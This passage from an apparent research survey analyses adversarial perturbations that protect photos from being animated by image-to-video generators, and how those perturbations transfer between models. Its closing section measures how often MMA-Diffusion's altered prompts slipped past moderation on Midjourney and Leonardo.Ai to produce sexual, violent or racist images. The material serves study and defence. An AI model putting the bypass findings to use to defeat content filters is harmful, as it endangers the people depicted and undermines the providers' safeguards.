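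The earliest such point is the video autoencoder. It shrinks each frame to a smaller grid, as the image autoencoder in Stable Diffusion does, but many recent video autoencoders also compress time. If one encodes the first frame alone and each later group of four frames together, a 17-frame clip becomes five latent slices. In Wan, the photo is the first of these frames and the other 16 are blank. The autoencoder is usually causal, so a slice can depend on earlier frames but not later ones.

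The general objective at this point is to push the photo's latent away from its true value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder. The search has to start from a little random noise, because with no perturbation the distance is zero and so is its gradient. In a common variant, the owner instead pulls the latent towards that of some other picture. PhotoGuard, a 2023 method for protecting photos from image editors, has a version of this kind.

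Long and colleagues tried the PhotoGuard version on Wan 2.1 and found that it corrupted the first slice but barely changed the later ones, so the video soon recovered. The photo occupies only the first frame, and its influence on a slice fades as more blank frames separate them. The gradients fade in the same way, so the optimiser uses nearly all of the allowed pixel change to corrupt the first slice.

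The target made this worse, because it too consisted of one picture followed by blanks. In the later slices, the photo's latent and the target's were already almost the same, which left little to optimise. Immune2V fills every frame of the target with a copy of the other picture and adds up the distances over all slices:

$$L_{\text{ST}}=\sum_{t}\|z_t^{\text{adv}}-z_t^{\text{target}}\|_2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent slice at position $t$. Every slice now starts far from its target and contributes a useful gradient.

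Long and colleagues support this with a plot of how much each slice deviates, but the generated clips are better evidence. They define deviation as the distance between the target and the *unaltered* photo, so a target with a picture in every frame will score high whether or not the perturbation gets close to it.

### The second stream

Wan receives CLIP's summary of the photo as well as the autoencoder's encoding of it. Long and colleagues call the autoencoder's path the spatial-temporal stream and CLIP's path the semantic stream. If a perturbation damages only the spatial-temporal stream, Wan still receives an intact summary from CLIP.

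They tested how much this matters by generating one video from a clean photo and one from an altered photo, and measuring how much the two differed at each denoising step. When the perturbation targeted only the autoencoder and the prompt fitted the photo, the difference shrank quickly. When they left the photo clean but used an unrelated prompt (a dragon for a photo of a swan), the difference grew, and the video matched neither the photo nor the prompt.

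Immune2V therefore imitates the effect of a bad prompt. It first runs the generator with an unrelated prompt and stores the intermediate latents of the failed video. It then alters the photo so that, with an ordinary prompt, the network's early layers respond as they did in the failed run. This slowed the altered video's return towards the clean one by about a third but did not stop it.

The tests used 50 photos, mostly opening frames from DAVIS, a collection of short videos. Long and colleagues measured subject consistency, the similarity between consecutive frames according to the image encoder DINO. It was 95.9 for unprotected photos, 93.6 with PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 91.7 with Immune2V. Immune2V's autoencoder loss alone lowered it to 92.1, while the semantic loss alone lowered it only to 93.7. By this measure, most of the damage came through the autoencoder stream, even though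 a fitting prompt supposedly repairs damage there. The semantic loss contributed more to the drop in aesthetic score, which fell from 5.24 without protection to 4.87 with the autoencoder loss alone and about 4.35 with both losses.

For each of 30 scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared a video made under Immune2V with one made under PhotoGuard's encoder attack. It judged the subject less consistent under Immune2V in 17 scenes and the motion less natural in 21. The first result is hardly different from chance.

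Immune2V let each pixel value change by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, at least twice the limit of the other methods in this section. A limit of 16 only slightly reduced how closely the generated frames resembled the photo (83.6, compared with 85.0 without protection). At 32, the perturbation is probably visible. Gemini also compared the first frames of the videos, and the scores make sense only if it judged the Immune2V frame more distorted than the clean one in all 30 scenes.

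### How later frames draw on the photo

Even an intact latent can affect frame 10 only if its information reaches that frame, which in recent generators happens mainly through attention. *LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) analysed what information from the photo can reach later frames this way.

The photo enters the network as a set of tokens, each standing for a patch of the picture and each with its own key and value. As in cross-attention, a later token $m$ receives a weighted mix of the values,

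$$o_m=\sum_i \alpha_{mi}v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of photo token $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{mi}$ are never negative and add up to 1.

In a simplified example, the values are single numbers: 1 for the face, 3 for the hat and 9 for the wall. A token that is turning into the face puts most of its weight on the first value and receives something near 1. The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between 1 and 9. If a perturbation moves every value 30% of the way towards the midpoint, 5, the values become 2.2, 3.6 and 7.8, and later tokens can only receive something within that narrower range. If all three values became 5, every token would receive 5, and the attention would carry no information to distinguish the face from the wall.

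Li and colleagues prove the general version. Let $R$ be the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values. Then, for any attention weights,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|o_m-\bar o\|^2\le R^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of later tokens and $\bar o$ is the average of what they receive. The reason is short. Every $o_m$ is an average of points in the ball, so it lies in the ball too, and the spread around the mean can't exceed the spread around the ball's centre. In the example, $R$ falls from 4 to 2.8 and the bound from 16 to 7.84.

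The bound covers one attention operation, but a real generator has many layers and denoising steps, so Li and colleagues shrank the values directly inside working models. A contraction of 20% produced visible artefacts on the face, and at 30% the video collapsed into blocks of colour with no recognisable subject. Random changes of the same size did much less harm. Generators are therefore sensitive to the spread of the values, but editing the values inside the network is much easier than changing them through a photo's pixels.

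LETHE's first loss tries to do the latter. For each layer and attention head, it lowers the share of the values' total energy that the tokens don't have in common:

$$L_{\text{vc}}=\frac{\sum_i\|v_i-\bar v\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}.$$

A second loss increases the similarity between the later frames' queries and the photo's keys, so that these frames depend more on the photo even as it provides less useful information.

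Li and colleagues tested LETHE on Wan 2.1 with 350 portraits from CelebV-Text, a set of face videos, at a pixel limit of 16. The cosine similarity between a face-recognition model's embeddings of the generated frames and the original photo fell from 0.817 without protection to 0.428 with it. The first loss alone lowered similarity to 0.590, about the same as their re-run of I2VGuard (0.582), but damaged video quality more. The value analysis gave them a useful target, but LETHE's lead in hiding identity depended on the second loss.

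### Freezing the photo or cutting it loose

In *Vid-Freeze*, Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues (2025) also direct attention towards the photo, but to keep the video still. If every later frame draws only on the first frame, each should become a copy of it. They first tested this on Stable Video Diffusion by overwriting the attention weights between frames, and the resulting videos were static. The perturbation then only has to push the model's own attention weights towards that pattern.

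Pointing attention at the first frame is straightforward in Stable Video Diffusion, because it has separate attention layers for time. It worked less well in CogVideoX, which handles space and time together. For that model, Vid-Freeze minimises the sum of the squared attention weights. Each token's weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. With four tokens, the weights $(1,0,0,0)$ give 1, while four weights of ¼ give ¼. Minimising this loss should therefore spread attention evenly, but Chowdhury and colleagues found that attention shifted towards the first frame, and it isn't obvious why.

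The attack reduces motion in both models. In tests with 100 images per model and a pixel limit of 16, the average optical flow, which measures how far things appear to move between frames, fell from 0.647 to 0.050 on CogVideoX-2B and from 4.096 to 0.168 on Stable Video Diffusion. The researchers used only images that the models animated well, so poor animation of the originals can't account for the stillness.

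I2V-DETACH, by Lee and colleagues, takes the opposite approach, lowering the attention scores between later frames and the photo and raising the scores among the later frames. On CogVideoX-5B, the share of attention that later frames paid to the photo fell from 8.7% to 1.5%. The share fell less on two other open generators, from 8.3% to 5.1% on LTX-Video and from 23.7% to 17.8% on Open-Sora 1.2.

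LETHE draws attention towards the photo and I2V-DETACH draws it away, yet both make the subject harder to recognise. This is possible because the result depends both on how much a frame draws on the photo and on what information the photo's values carry. Vid-Freeze leaves those values largely intact, so a frame that relies on them reproduces the photo. LETHE makes the values alike, so a frame that relies on them just as much comes out blurred. I2V-DETACH makes the later frames draw less on the photo.

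Lee and colleagues tested the attack on 100 image-prompt pairs from VBench, a standard benchmark for video generators, with a pixel limit of 8. On CogVideoX, the attack lowered the DINO similarity between the photo and the generated frames from 89.2 to 65.5. In the ablation, strengthening attention among later frames alone lowered the similarity further (to 72.4) than weakening their attention to the photo alone (to 78.2). But Lee and colleagues report that strengthening attention alone made the video livelier without separating it from the photo, which the similarity score doesn't reflect.

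A variant of I2V-DETACH that also alters the photo's frequency components makes different generators fail in different ways. On CogVideoX, the aesthetic score fell only from 60.5 to 59.5, so the stranger may get a clean-looking video of someone or something else. On LTX-Video, the picture was often badly distorted.

They also trained a single perturbation to protect any photo, which would save the owner those ten minutes. This perturbation lowered the similarity only to 83.5.

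### Hiding the face

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, tried to destroy the features from which the generator builds a recognisable person. They visualised the features in each layer and found recognisable content only after the 19th layer of Open-Sora and the 27th of CogVideoX. The third layer had almost none. Their main loss makes the features in the last three layers resemble those in the third, which leaves little meaningful content where the network normally has most. Another loss pulls the features towards those of an unrelated picture.

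Most methods alter a photo by changing its red, green and blue values directly. In Anti-I2V, Vu and colleagues instead change two colour channels that are separate from brightness, then adjust the photo's low frequencies, the broad patterns that denoising is less likely to remove.

The Anti-I2V experiments used 5,000 videos generated from 1,000 CelebV-Text portraits, again with a pixel limit of 16. Face similarity fell from 0.721 to 0.448 on CogVideoX-5B, from 0.598 to 0.461 on Open-Sora 1.2, and from 0.528 to 0.151 on DynamiCrafter, an older design. The best earlier results in the comparison were 0.554, 0.493 and 0.262, respectively. On full-body actions from UCF101, Anti-I2V's lead on CogVideoX almost disappeared, at 0.346 compared with 0.355 for the best earlier method.

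Much of Anti-I2V's lead on CogVideoX portraits seems to come from how it alters the photo. On a subset of 200 videos, the same losses reached 0.46 with the colour and frequency changes but only 0.55 with ordinary pixel changes, which is about what VGMShield scored on the full set. VGMShield was designed in 2024 for Stable Video Diffusion. Vu and colleagues write that it performs poorly on other models, but it hid identity better than any other baseline they tested on CogVideoX portraits.

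The table gives one main result for each method. The I2VGuard result is from Lee and colleagues' re-run. The results can't be used to rank the methods because they are based on different measures and photos.

| Method | What it disrupts | Generator and photos | Pixel limit | Measure | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGuard | Encoder output, attention and denoised latent | CogVideoX-5B, VBench | 8 | DINO similarity to the photo | 89.2 | 83.0 |
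| Vid-Freeze | Motion | CogVideoX-2B, web images | 16 | Optical flow | 0.647 | 0.050 |
| Immune2V | Both image streams | Wan 2.1, mostly DAVIS | 32 | Subject consistency | 95.9 | 91.7 |
| Anti-I2V | Identity, through deep-layer features | CogVideoX-5B, CelebV-Text | 16 | Face similarity | 0.721 | 0.448 |
| LETHE | Diversity of attention values | Wan 2.1, CelebV-Text | 16 | Face similarity | 0.817 | 0.428 |
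| I2V-DETACH | Grounding in the photo | CogVideoX-5B, VBench | 8 | DINO similarity to the photo | 89.2 | 65.5 |

### Are modern video autoencoders robust?

Gui and colleagues describe I2VGuard as highly effective on both CogVideoX and Stable Video Diffusion. Long and colleagues, however, say it clearly beat earlier methods only on Stable Video Diffusion and gained little on CogVideoX, which Gui and colleagues attributed to the robustness of modern video autoencoders.

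Stable Video Diffusion inherits much of its design from an image generator, so attacks developed for image encoders suit it well. CogVideoX's autoencoder compresses time, and Long and colleagues showed on Wan how a perturbation can fade in such an autoencoder. They also found DynamiCrafter, whose autoencoder doesn't compress time, much easier to disrupt than Wan, although they show only example clips. Consistent with this, Vu and colleagues reported a 71% drop in face similarity on DynamiCrafter and a 38% drop on CogVideoX. But DynamiCrafter also has an older denoising network, so the autoencoder may not be the cause.

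If CogVideoX's autoencoder were the main obstacle, attacks on the encoder alone should do especially badly on CogVideoX. Li and colleagues' tests allow a rough check because they used the same photos and the same limit on pixel changes for several methods, including *Anti-Prompt* (2026), which weakens the prompt's influence during denoising. The table gives face similarity on CelebV-Text.

| Protection | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-5B |
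|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.661 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.734 | 0.444 |
| I2VGuard | 0.582 | 0.492 |
| Anti-Prompt | 0.524 | 0.342 |
| LETHE | 0.428 | 0.297 |

PhotoGuard lowered the similarity by only 10% on Wan, as the explanation predicts, but by 33% on CogVideoX, where I2VGuard lowered it by 26%. Li and colleagues don't specify which version of PhotoGuard they ran. If it was the encoder version, then CogVideoX's autoencoder is not especially robust, and simply attacking it worked better than using I2VGuard's more elaborate losses.

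The pixel limits in Vid-Freeze also count against the explanation. CogVideoX froze reliably at a limit of 4, and the attack worked on many photos at 2, but Stable Video Diffusion needed 8. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest this is because Stable Video Diffusion adds noise to the input photo, which partly masks the perturbation. The two models needed different losses, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a very small perturbation evidently got through CogVideoX's autoencoder, which it has to do before it can affect attention.

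I2VGuard's losses seem a more likely cause. When Lee and colleagues re-ran I2VGuard on CogVideoX with the I2VGuard paper's limit of 8, the share of attention on the photo barely changed, from 8.7% to 8.0%. I2V-DETACH did far more damage with the same limit and autoencoder. I2VGuard's losses pull the attention and the denoised latent towards those of a black video, which doesn't necessarily stop later frames from using the photo.

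The perturbation limit also affects the results. When Chowdhury and colleagues re-ran I2VGuard at a limit of 16, the aesthetic score fell by 32% on CogVideoX but only 15% on Stable Video Diffusion, the reverse of the original pattern. All these re-runs use other researchers' reconstructions because Gui and colleagues' code isn't public. I think a modern video autoencoder weakens perturbations aimed at its own output, at least in Wan, but enough of the perturbation survives for a better-chosen loss to work.

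### What counts as protection

In Vid-Freeze, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a degraded video, which is what most of the other methods produce, can still harm the person it shows. If a fabricated clip shows a man hitting a child, warped hands don't change what he appears to be doing, and his face may still be recognisable. They would prefer a clip in which nothing happens.

*Anti-Prompt* argues, however, that a protector needs to succeed only once per video, because a single glaring error can make the clip unfit for convincing misuse. If someone wants to fake evidence or impersonate a relative on a call, people have to believe the video, and a face that melts for half a second may ruin the plan. But one error may not prevent the harm from a sexual clip made to humiliate someone, because the clip doesn't have to fool anybody.

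Freezing helps against that second kind of harm, because a static clip shows only what the photo already showed. But it leaves the person recognisable. A stranger who first used an image editor to undress her would already have a harmful picture, and preventing it from moving would help little.

Lee and colleagues instead object to degradation because the person often remains identifiable. They want the video to resemble the photo less, even if it still looks good and moves naturally. If the face does change, this protects the person in the photo from both deception and humiliation. But they don't aim to remove all resemblance, and people who know her may still recognize her from a partly changed face.

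Human judges haven't settled whether freezing a video or detaching it from the photo protects better. Judges in Chowdhury and colleagues' study rated the protection on CogVideoX at 4.9 out of 5 for Vid-Freeze and 2.9 for I2VGuard. Lee and colleagues asked 20 people which result protected the photo best, and they chose I2V-DETACH about 82% of the time on CogVideoX and 53% on LTX-Video. Neither study compared a frozen clip with a detached one. A perfectly frozen video would fail completely by Lee and colleagues' similarity measures, because every frame would match the photo.

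## When an attack carries over to another generator

The owner of a portrait and an attacker targeting a hosted generator must each prepare a picture on one generator and hope that it works on another, where it is usually much less effective.

### Reusing the method or reusing the picture

Papers on video generators often compare their results with attacks designed for image editors. This can look like evidence of image-to-video transfer, but usually the researchers have reused only the method. Let $L_M$ be an attack's loss computed on model $M$. For a photo $x$, the attack produces the perturbation

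$$\delta_M=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_M(x+\delta).$$

Researchers reuse a method when they take a loss devised for image models, compute $\delta_{\text{video}}$ on a video generator, and test the altered photo on that same generator. They reuse a perturbation when they compute $\delta_{\text{image}}$ on an image model and give the altered photo to the video generator without further changes. The owner of a photo needs a copy of the video generator and a data-centre GPU if only the method carries over, but a much smaller image model is enough if the perturbation carries over.

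EditShield and AdvPaint show that methods carry over well. EditShield was designed for editors that follow written instructions, and it pushes the photo's latent away from its true value. AdvPaint was designed for inpainting, and it disturbs the queries, keys and values in the attention layers. Lee and colleagues recomputed both attacks on each of three video generators, and for AdvPaint they also had to choose new layers to attack in each model. The table gives the DINO similarity between the photo and the generated frames, so lower numbers mean better protection.

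| Protection, computed on the generator tested | CogVideoX-5B | LTX-Video | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| EditShield | 86.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| AdvPaint | 78.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| I2VGuard | 83.0 | 73.4 | 77.7 |

AdvPaint did at least as well as I2VGuard on all three generators, although I2VGuard was designed for video. Li and colleagues got a similar result on CogVideoX, where PhotoGuard and two other image methods, AdvDM and SDS+, hid identity better than I2VGuard. On Wan, I2VGuard did better than all three image methods with portraits, but AdvDM was slightly ahead with action scenes. Li and colleagues label the comparison white-box, so they presumably computed these perturbations on the video generators too.

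None of this shows that a perturbation made on an image diffusion model works on a video generator. The papers on LETHE, Anti-I2V and I2V-DETACH report no such test, though other researchers may have run one. The closest evidence is Mirage's single video example and the attacks on video classifiers, which only had to cause a wrong label. Tests of transfer from one video generator to another are the best available guide.

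### What two generators can share

Transfer is easiest when the surrogate and the target share a component, because the attacker then has white-box access to that part of the target. The tampered paintings, for example, worked on adapters with a matching CLIP encoder and mostly failed on an adapter with a different one. A perturbation made on CLIP's image encoder should also distort the summary that Wan receives. The effect on the video is less certain, because most of the damage in the Immune2V experiments came through Wan's autoencoder.

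A shared autoencoder should help for the same reason. Li and colleagues note that early video generators, such as Stable Video Diffusion, took many of their components from image diffusion models. A perturbation aimed at an image model's autoencoder might therefore encounter nearly the same encoder in one of these generators. A direct test of image-to-video transfer would be most likely to succeed there, but success would be only weak evidence of transfer to Wan or CogVideoX, whose autoencoders also compress time.

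Encoders can also resemble each other more loosely, with similar relative distances between words even if the coordinates differ. Shi and colleagues assumed this when they built Mirage. For example, every well-trained encoder might place "cat" close to "kitten" and far from "tractor".

This explains transfer between safety checkers better than transfer between generators. In Mirage, the checker examines a newly generated picture whose visible content has changed, and any competent encoder should detect that change. A faint perturbation, by contrast, changes almost nothing a person can see. It exploits how one encoder processes pixels, and another encoder can arrange concepts in the same way but process pixels differently. This may be why the adversarial illusions didn't transfer from a convolutional CLIP encoder to ImageBind, even though the CLIP encoder had also learned to match pictures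 with captions.

### When the text encoder is no longer CLIP

The altered prompts in MMA-Diffusion exploit how CLIP embeds meaningless strings, so they depend on the target having a similar text encoder. Many of them still worked on SDXL, but newer generators, including Wan, often encode the prompt with T5 or another language model.

Such prompts are likely to fail on these generators for two reasons. A language model splits text differently from CLIP, so the fragments that the search combined may not reach the encoder as the same units. It also learned only from text, not from pictures as CLIP did, so nothing links a meaningless string to the concept that CLIP happened to associate with it.

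Requests reworded in ordinary English should carry over from CLIP to a language model much better, because every text encoder has to handle ordinary English. A language model may even follow hints and indirect descriptions more closely than CLIP does. Replacing CLIP would then stop attacks that exploit its quirks but do little against attacks that rely on the prompt's meaning. It would not directly affect attacks that use a perturbed photo, because the photo doesn't pass through the text encoder.

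The published tests don't settle this prediction. A proper test would give a generator with a language-model encoder both prompts optimised on CLIP and the same requests in plain words. RunawayEvil tested older prompt attacks on Wan but left out the plain requests.

### Does a common architecture help?

Two generators can also process a photo in similar ways without sharing any weights. Li and colleagues made LETHE's perturbations on Wan 2.1 and tested them on four other generators. On LightX2V and AccVideo, which have the same architecture as Wan, all four measures of identity and quality fell by about 40%. They had fallen by 39% to 56% on Wan with the CelebV-Text portraits, so most of the protection carried over. On Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video, identity similarity fell by about 30%.

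The larger effect on Wan's relatives is consistent with architecture mattering. But models with the same architecture often also reuse the original's autoencoder or start from its weights, so architecture may not be the only cause. The results on the other two models are harder to explain, because the effect on identity was about the same for both, even though LTX-Video is a transformer like Wan and Stable Video Diffusion has an older design.

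Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbation transfers because all these generators pass on information from the photo through attention. If a perturbation makes the photo's features more alike in Wan, it may do the same in the other generators. They present this as a hypothesis and leave it to future work. It could be tested by measuring the spread of the attention values inside Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video. If the spread doesn't shrink there, something else must be causing the damage.

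Vu and colleagues used CogVideoX to make Anti-I2V's perturbations, then resized the altered photos for Open-Sora and DynamiCrafter. The table compares these perturbations with ones made on the target model itself. The transfer test seems to have used only a subset of the portraits, so small differences mean little.

| Generator tested | Measure | Unprotected | Made on the target | Made on CogVideoX |
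|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 | Face similarity | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.467 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | DINO similarity | 0.811 | 0.713 | 0.736 |
| DynamiCrafter | Face similarity | 0.528 | 0.151 | 0.294 |
| DynamiCrafter | DINO similarity | 0.622 | 0.167 | 0.620 |
| DynamiCrafter | Video quality | 0.794 | 0.047 | 0.491 |

The perturbation made on CogVideoX hid faces on Open-Sora almost as well as one made on Open-Sora itself. Both models are transformers, so this fits the idea that a shared architecture helps an attack transfer.

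On DynamiCrafter, the transferred perturbation cut face similarity by 44%, twice as much as on Open-Sora, but left DINO similarity unchanged. The face had changed enough to disrupt face recognition, while the picture as a whole stayed as close to the photo as before. A perturbation made on DynamiCrafter itself sharply lowered both scores.

DynamiCrafter's faces may also be easy to disturb. When computed on CogVideoX, all five older methods in the comparison lowered face similarity on DynamiCrafter by 36% to 46%, and two did slightly better than Anti-I2V. On Open-Sora, two of the five had no protective effect. Testing DynamiCrafter with random noise of the same size would help, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

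### How much of the advantage survives

Lee and colleagues ran the most complete transfer tests. They made perturbations on each of three generators and tried them on the other two. The table again gives DINO similarity to the photo.

| Made on | Tested on | Unprotected | Best other method | I2V-DETACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | LTX-Video | 81.0 | 74.3 (Anti-I2V) | 72.3 |
| CogVideoX | Open-Sora | 87.3 | 81.0 (I2VGuard) | 79.1 |
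| LTX-Video | CogVideoX | 89.2 | 84.6 (AdvPaint) | 82.2 |
| LTX-Video | Open-Sora | 87.3 | 81.8 (EditShield) | 80.1 |
| Open-Sora | CogVideoX | 89.2 | 81.8 (AdvPaint) | 79.8 |
| Open-Sora | LTX-Video | 81.0 | 72.1 (AdvPaint) | 69.7 |

I2V-DETACH came first every time, but by only about two points. Its lead was 13 points when Lee and colleagues both computed and tested the perturbations on CogVideoX. I2V-DETACH lowered the similarity by 24 points in that test, but perturbations made on the other two generators lowered it by only seven or nine. Most of the gain from the method's detailed attack on attention seems specific to the model used to compute it.

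In four of the six tests, the best of the other methods was one designed for image editing. This also supports reusing image methods for video, though these perturbations, too, came from video generators.

The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of method. Against CogVideoX, all five methods worked better when computed on Open-Sora than on LTX-Video. I2VGuard and Anti-I2V lowered the similarity from 89.2 without protection to only 88.1 and 88.2 when computed on LTX-Video, but to 83.2 and 82.0 when computed on Open-Sora. The three generators organise attention differently, and it isn't obvious from their designs why Open-Sora is the better surrogate.

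EditShield's perturbations worked better on CogVideoX when they were computed on another model. Those computed on CogVideoX lowered the similarity to 86.1, while those from LTX-Video lowered it to 85.2 and those from Open-Sora to 84.3. This result is odder, because a perturbation should work best on the model used to make it. Perhaps the optimisation on CogVideoX went badly, and the other perturbations did some general damage that doesn't depend on the generator. These transfer tests also lack a comparison with random noise, so it's unclear how much of each small drop comes from such damage.

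### A commercial generator

Lee and colleagues also tried 30 photos on Luma Ray 3.2, the only commercial generator in these transfer tests, and on the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They don't name the surrogate. On Wan, I2V-DETACH lowered DINO similarity from 92.4 to 83.3. On Luma, similarity fell from 83.6 to 78.6 with I2V-DETACH, 79.5 with I2VGuard and 79.9 with EditShield. I2V-DETACH's lead of about one point on Luma could easily be chance with only 30 photos.

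A drop of five points is also small in practice. A protected photo on Luma resembled its video only slightly less than an unprotected photo did on LTX-Video, a weaker open model, where the score was 81.0. The person in a protected photo would probably still be recognisable in the video. But all five methods had some measurable effect on Luma, even though its architecture, training data and image processing are not public.

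### A test on world models

Visual world models are video generators that start from one picture and produce the scene a few frames at a time, while the user steers by moving a camera or pressing keys. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) attacked two open ones. Astra, built on Wan 2.1, follows a continuous camera path, while Matrix-Game 2.0 takes game commands.

The attacker alters only the starting picture and knows neither what the video should look like nor what the user will do. Without a correct video to compare with, the attack has to target something inside the model. In place of the noise itself, these models predict a velocity. If $z$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is random noise, training mixes them as

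$$z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict $v=\epsilon-z$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and subtracts the predicted velocity in small steps until $t=0$. The attack that worked best overall simply makes the predicted velocity as small as possible:

$$L=\|v_\theta\|_2^2.$$

For simplicity, suppose the clean latent is a single number, 2, and the noise is 10. The correct velocity is 8, and subtracting it from 10 gives 2. If the perturbation halves the predicted velocity at every step, the model subtracts only 4 in total and ends at 6, halfway between the clean latent and the noise. The model then uses these half-denoised frames as the history for later frames, so the damage builds up.

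Shen and colleagues attack only the early steps, when the latent is almost pure noise, so the attacker doesn't need to know the clean latent. Restricting the attack to these steps was essential, because when they spread it over all steps, Astra's videos looked about as good as those from unaltered pictures.

Shen and colleagues tested 100 pictures on each model, with three control sequences per picture. The attack lowered the imaging quality score from 0.690 to 0.513 on Astra and from 0.648 to 0.442 on Matrix-Game. Random noise with the same mean and variance as the perturbation lowered these scores only to 0.680 and 0.647, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern and not just its size. They also searched for camera paths that resisted the attack and optimised the perturbation against those. This made little difference on the full test set, probably because the simple attack already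 worked for most paths.

The transfer test was much smaller, with ten pictures resized to fit the other model. Perturbations made on Matrix-Game lowered Astra's imaging quality from 0.553 to 0.515 and its background consistency from 0.878 to 0.846. Perturbations made on Astra had hardly any effect on Matrix-Game, whose imaging quality fell from 0.659 to 0.645 and background consistency from 0.955 to 0.954.

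### Resizing and compression

Shen and colleagues think that resizing probably destroyed the perturbation. For example, if a perturbation adds 5 to one pixel and subtracts 5 from the next, shrinking the picture to half its width averages the two pixels, and the changes cancel. A perturbation that adds 5 to every pixel in a patch survives.

This could also explain why attacks transferred only from Matrix-Game to Astra. Astra's pictures measured 832 by 480 pixels and Matrix-Game's 640 by 352. Moving a picture from Astra to Matrix-Game therefore shrank it, removing 44% of its pixels, while moving one the other way enlarged it, which keeps more of the pattern. Matrix-Game doesn't seem to be harder to attack in general, because more kinds of perturbation worked on it than on Astra in the white-box tests.

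But the experiment doesn't isolate resizing, because the two models also differ in their training and controls. It also used only ten pictures. To measure the effect of resizing alone, one could shrink Astra's altered pictures, enlarge them again and give them back to Astra.

Resizing doesn't always defeat a perturbation. Vu and colleagues also resized their photos, but Anti-I2V hid faces on Open-Sora almost as well as without transfer. Anti-I2V changes colour and broad patterns, which should survive resizing better than fine detail. The two older methods that failed on Open-Sora changed the pixels directly, which fits this explanation, though they also used different losses from Anti-I2V.

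JPEG compression also discards fine detail. In a test on Astra that kept the same model, it removed about nine-tenths of the attack's effect on imaging quality. A perturbation like this one could fail on another generator simply because a website had compressed the photo. Anti-I2V was again less affected. Compression raised its face similarity on CogVideoX only from 0.46 to 0.47.

### A different autoencoder, and overfitting

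Even an undamaged perturbation may fail because the target encodes the photo differently. EditShield is a useful case because it attacks only the autoencoder's output. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Open-Sora, it lowered DINO similarity by 17 points when the perturbation was computed on Open-Sora itself, but by only three to five when it was computed on either of the other two generators. On LTX-Video, the drop was 11 points with LTX-Video's own perturbation and three to six with the others. Perturbations from another generator thus had roughly a sixth to a half of the effect. This would be expected if each autoencoder responds to different pixel patterns.

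The more general problem is overfitting to the surrogate. An optimiser uses whatever lowers the loss on that model, including quirks of its weights that no other model shares. A more elaborate loss gives the optimiser more of these quirks to exploit, which may be why I2V-DETACH lost most of its lead when transferred.

Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, argue that earlier research focused on better optimisation methods, while the results still depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Their surrogate is a classifier trained to recognise pictures with varying amounts of noise. The attack adds fresh noise at every step, so the perturbation can't depend on details that noise would erase. Lei and colleagues report that the attack transferred better to other image classifiers than existing attacks did, and that it also disrupted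 image editing by a diffusion model that hadn't been used in the attack. They didn't test video generators.

Another remedy is to compute the perturbation on several models at once, which helped a little with video classifiers. For generators, the hardware it requires is a serious obstacle. Vu and colleagues point out that DORMANT, which protects photos against animation driven by a sequence of poses, already uses several models and needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

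## How success is measured, and what the numbers leave out

Published success rates for the same attack can differ more than seventeenfold. Yang and colleagues reported that MMA-Diffusion's altered prompts succeeded 83% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), ran the same prompt attack on the same generator and got 4.75%. Both figures can be right, because the tests were different. Yang and colleagues filtered prompts with a word list, asked only for sexual content and gave every prompt four chances. Jin, Weng and colleagues filtered prompts with a language model, added a safety checker and asked for several kinds of harmful content.

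### Ten tries for each target

MMA-Diffusion's best-known result is an 83.33% success rate in a 2023 test on Midjourney. Yang and colleagues took 30 target prompts on six themes and made ten altered prompts for each. They counted a target as a success if at least one of its ten prompts passed moderation and produced a picture that human evaluators considered faithful and of high quality. The attack succeeded on 25 of the 30 targets by this measure, but the success rates for single prompts were much lower.

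| Theme | Altered prompts | Midjourney: passed moderation | Midjourney: succeeded, of those that passed | Midjourney: succeeded overall | Leonardo.Ai: succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 50 | 22% | 18% | 3.96% | 38% |
| Blood | 30 | 55% | 50% | 28% | 87% |
| Horror | 90 | 70% | 59% | 41% | 86% |
| Racism | 30 | 63% | 16% | 10% | 73% |
| Politics | 50 | 66% | 64% | 42% | 88% |
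| Well-known people | 50 | 100% | 49% | 49% | 58% |

For adult content, 11 of the 50 prompts passed moderation and about two of those produced the content, for an overall success rate of $0.22\times0.18=3.96\%$. Even this rate uses a lenient criterion, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of four images showed the content.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

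$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=4\%$ and $n=10$, the formula gives $1-0.96^{10}\approx 34\%$. Applying it to each theme and averaging over the 30 targets gives about 85%, close to the reported 83%. The 83% figure therefore accurately describes an attacker who makes ten attempts at each target, with most targets on themes that Midjourney filtered lightly. It is a poor measure of success on nudity. Only about two of the adult prompts worked, so at most about two of the five adult targets can have succeeded.

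The formula can also mislead, because attempts at the same target are rarely independent. On Leonardo.Ai it predicts success on practically all 30 targets, but the attack succeeded on 27. An average success rate of 20% per attempt could mean that each attempt has a one-in-five chance on every target, or that the attack always succeeds on one target in five and never on the rest. With ten attempts per target, the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds would rise to 89% in the first case and stay at 20% in the second.

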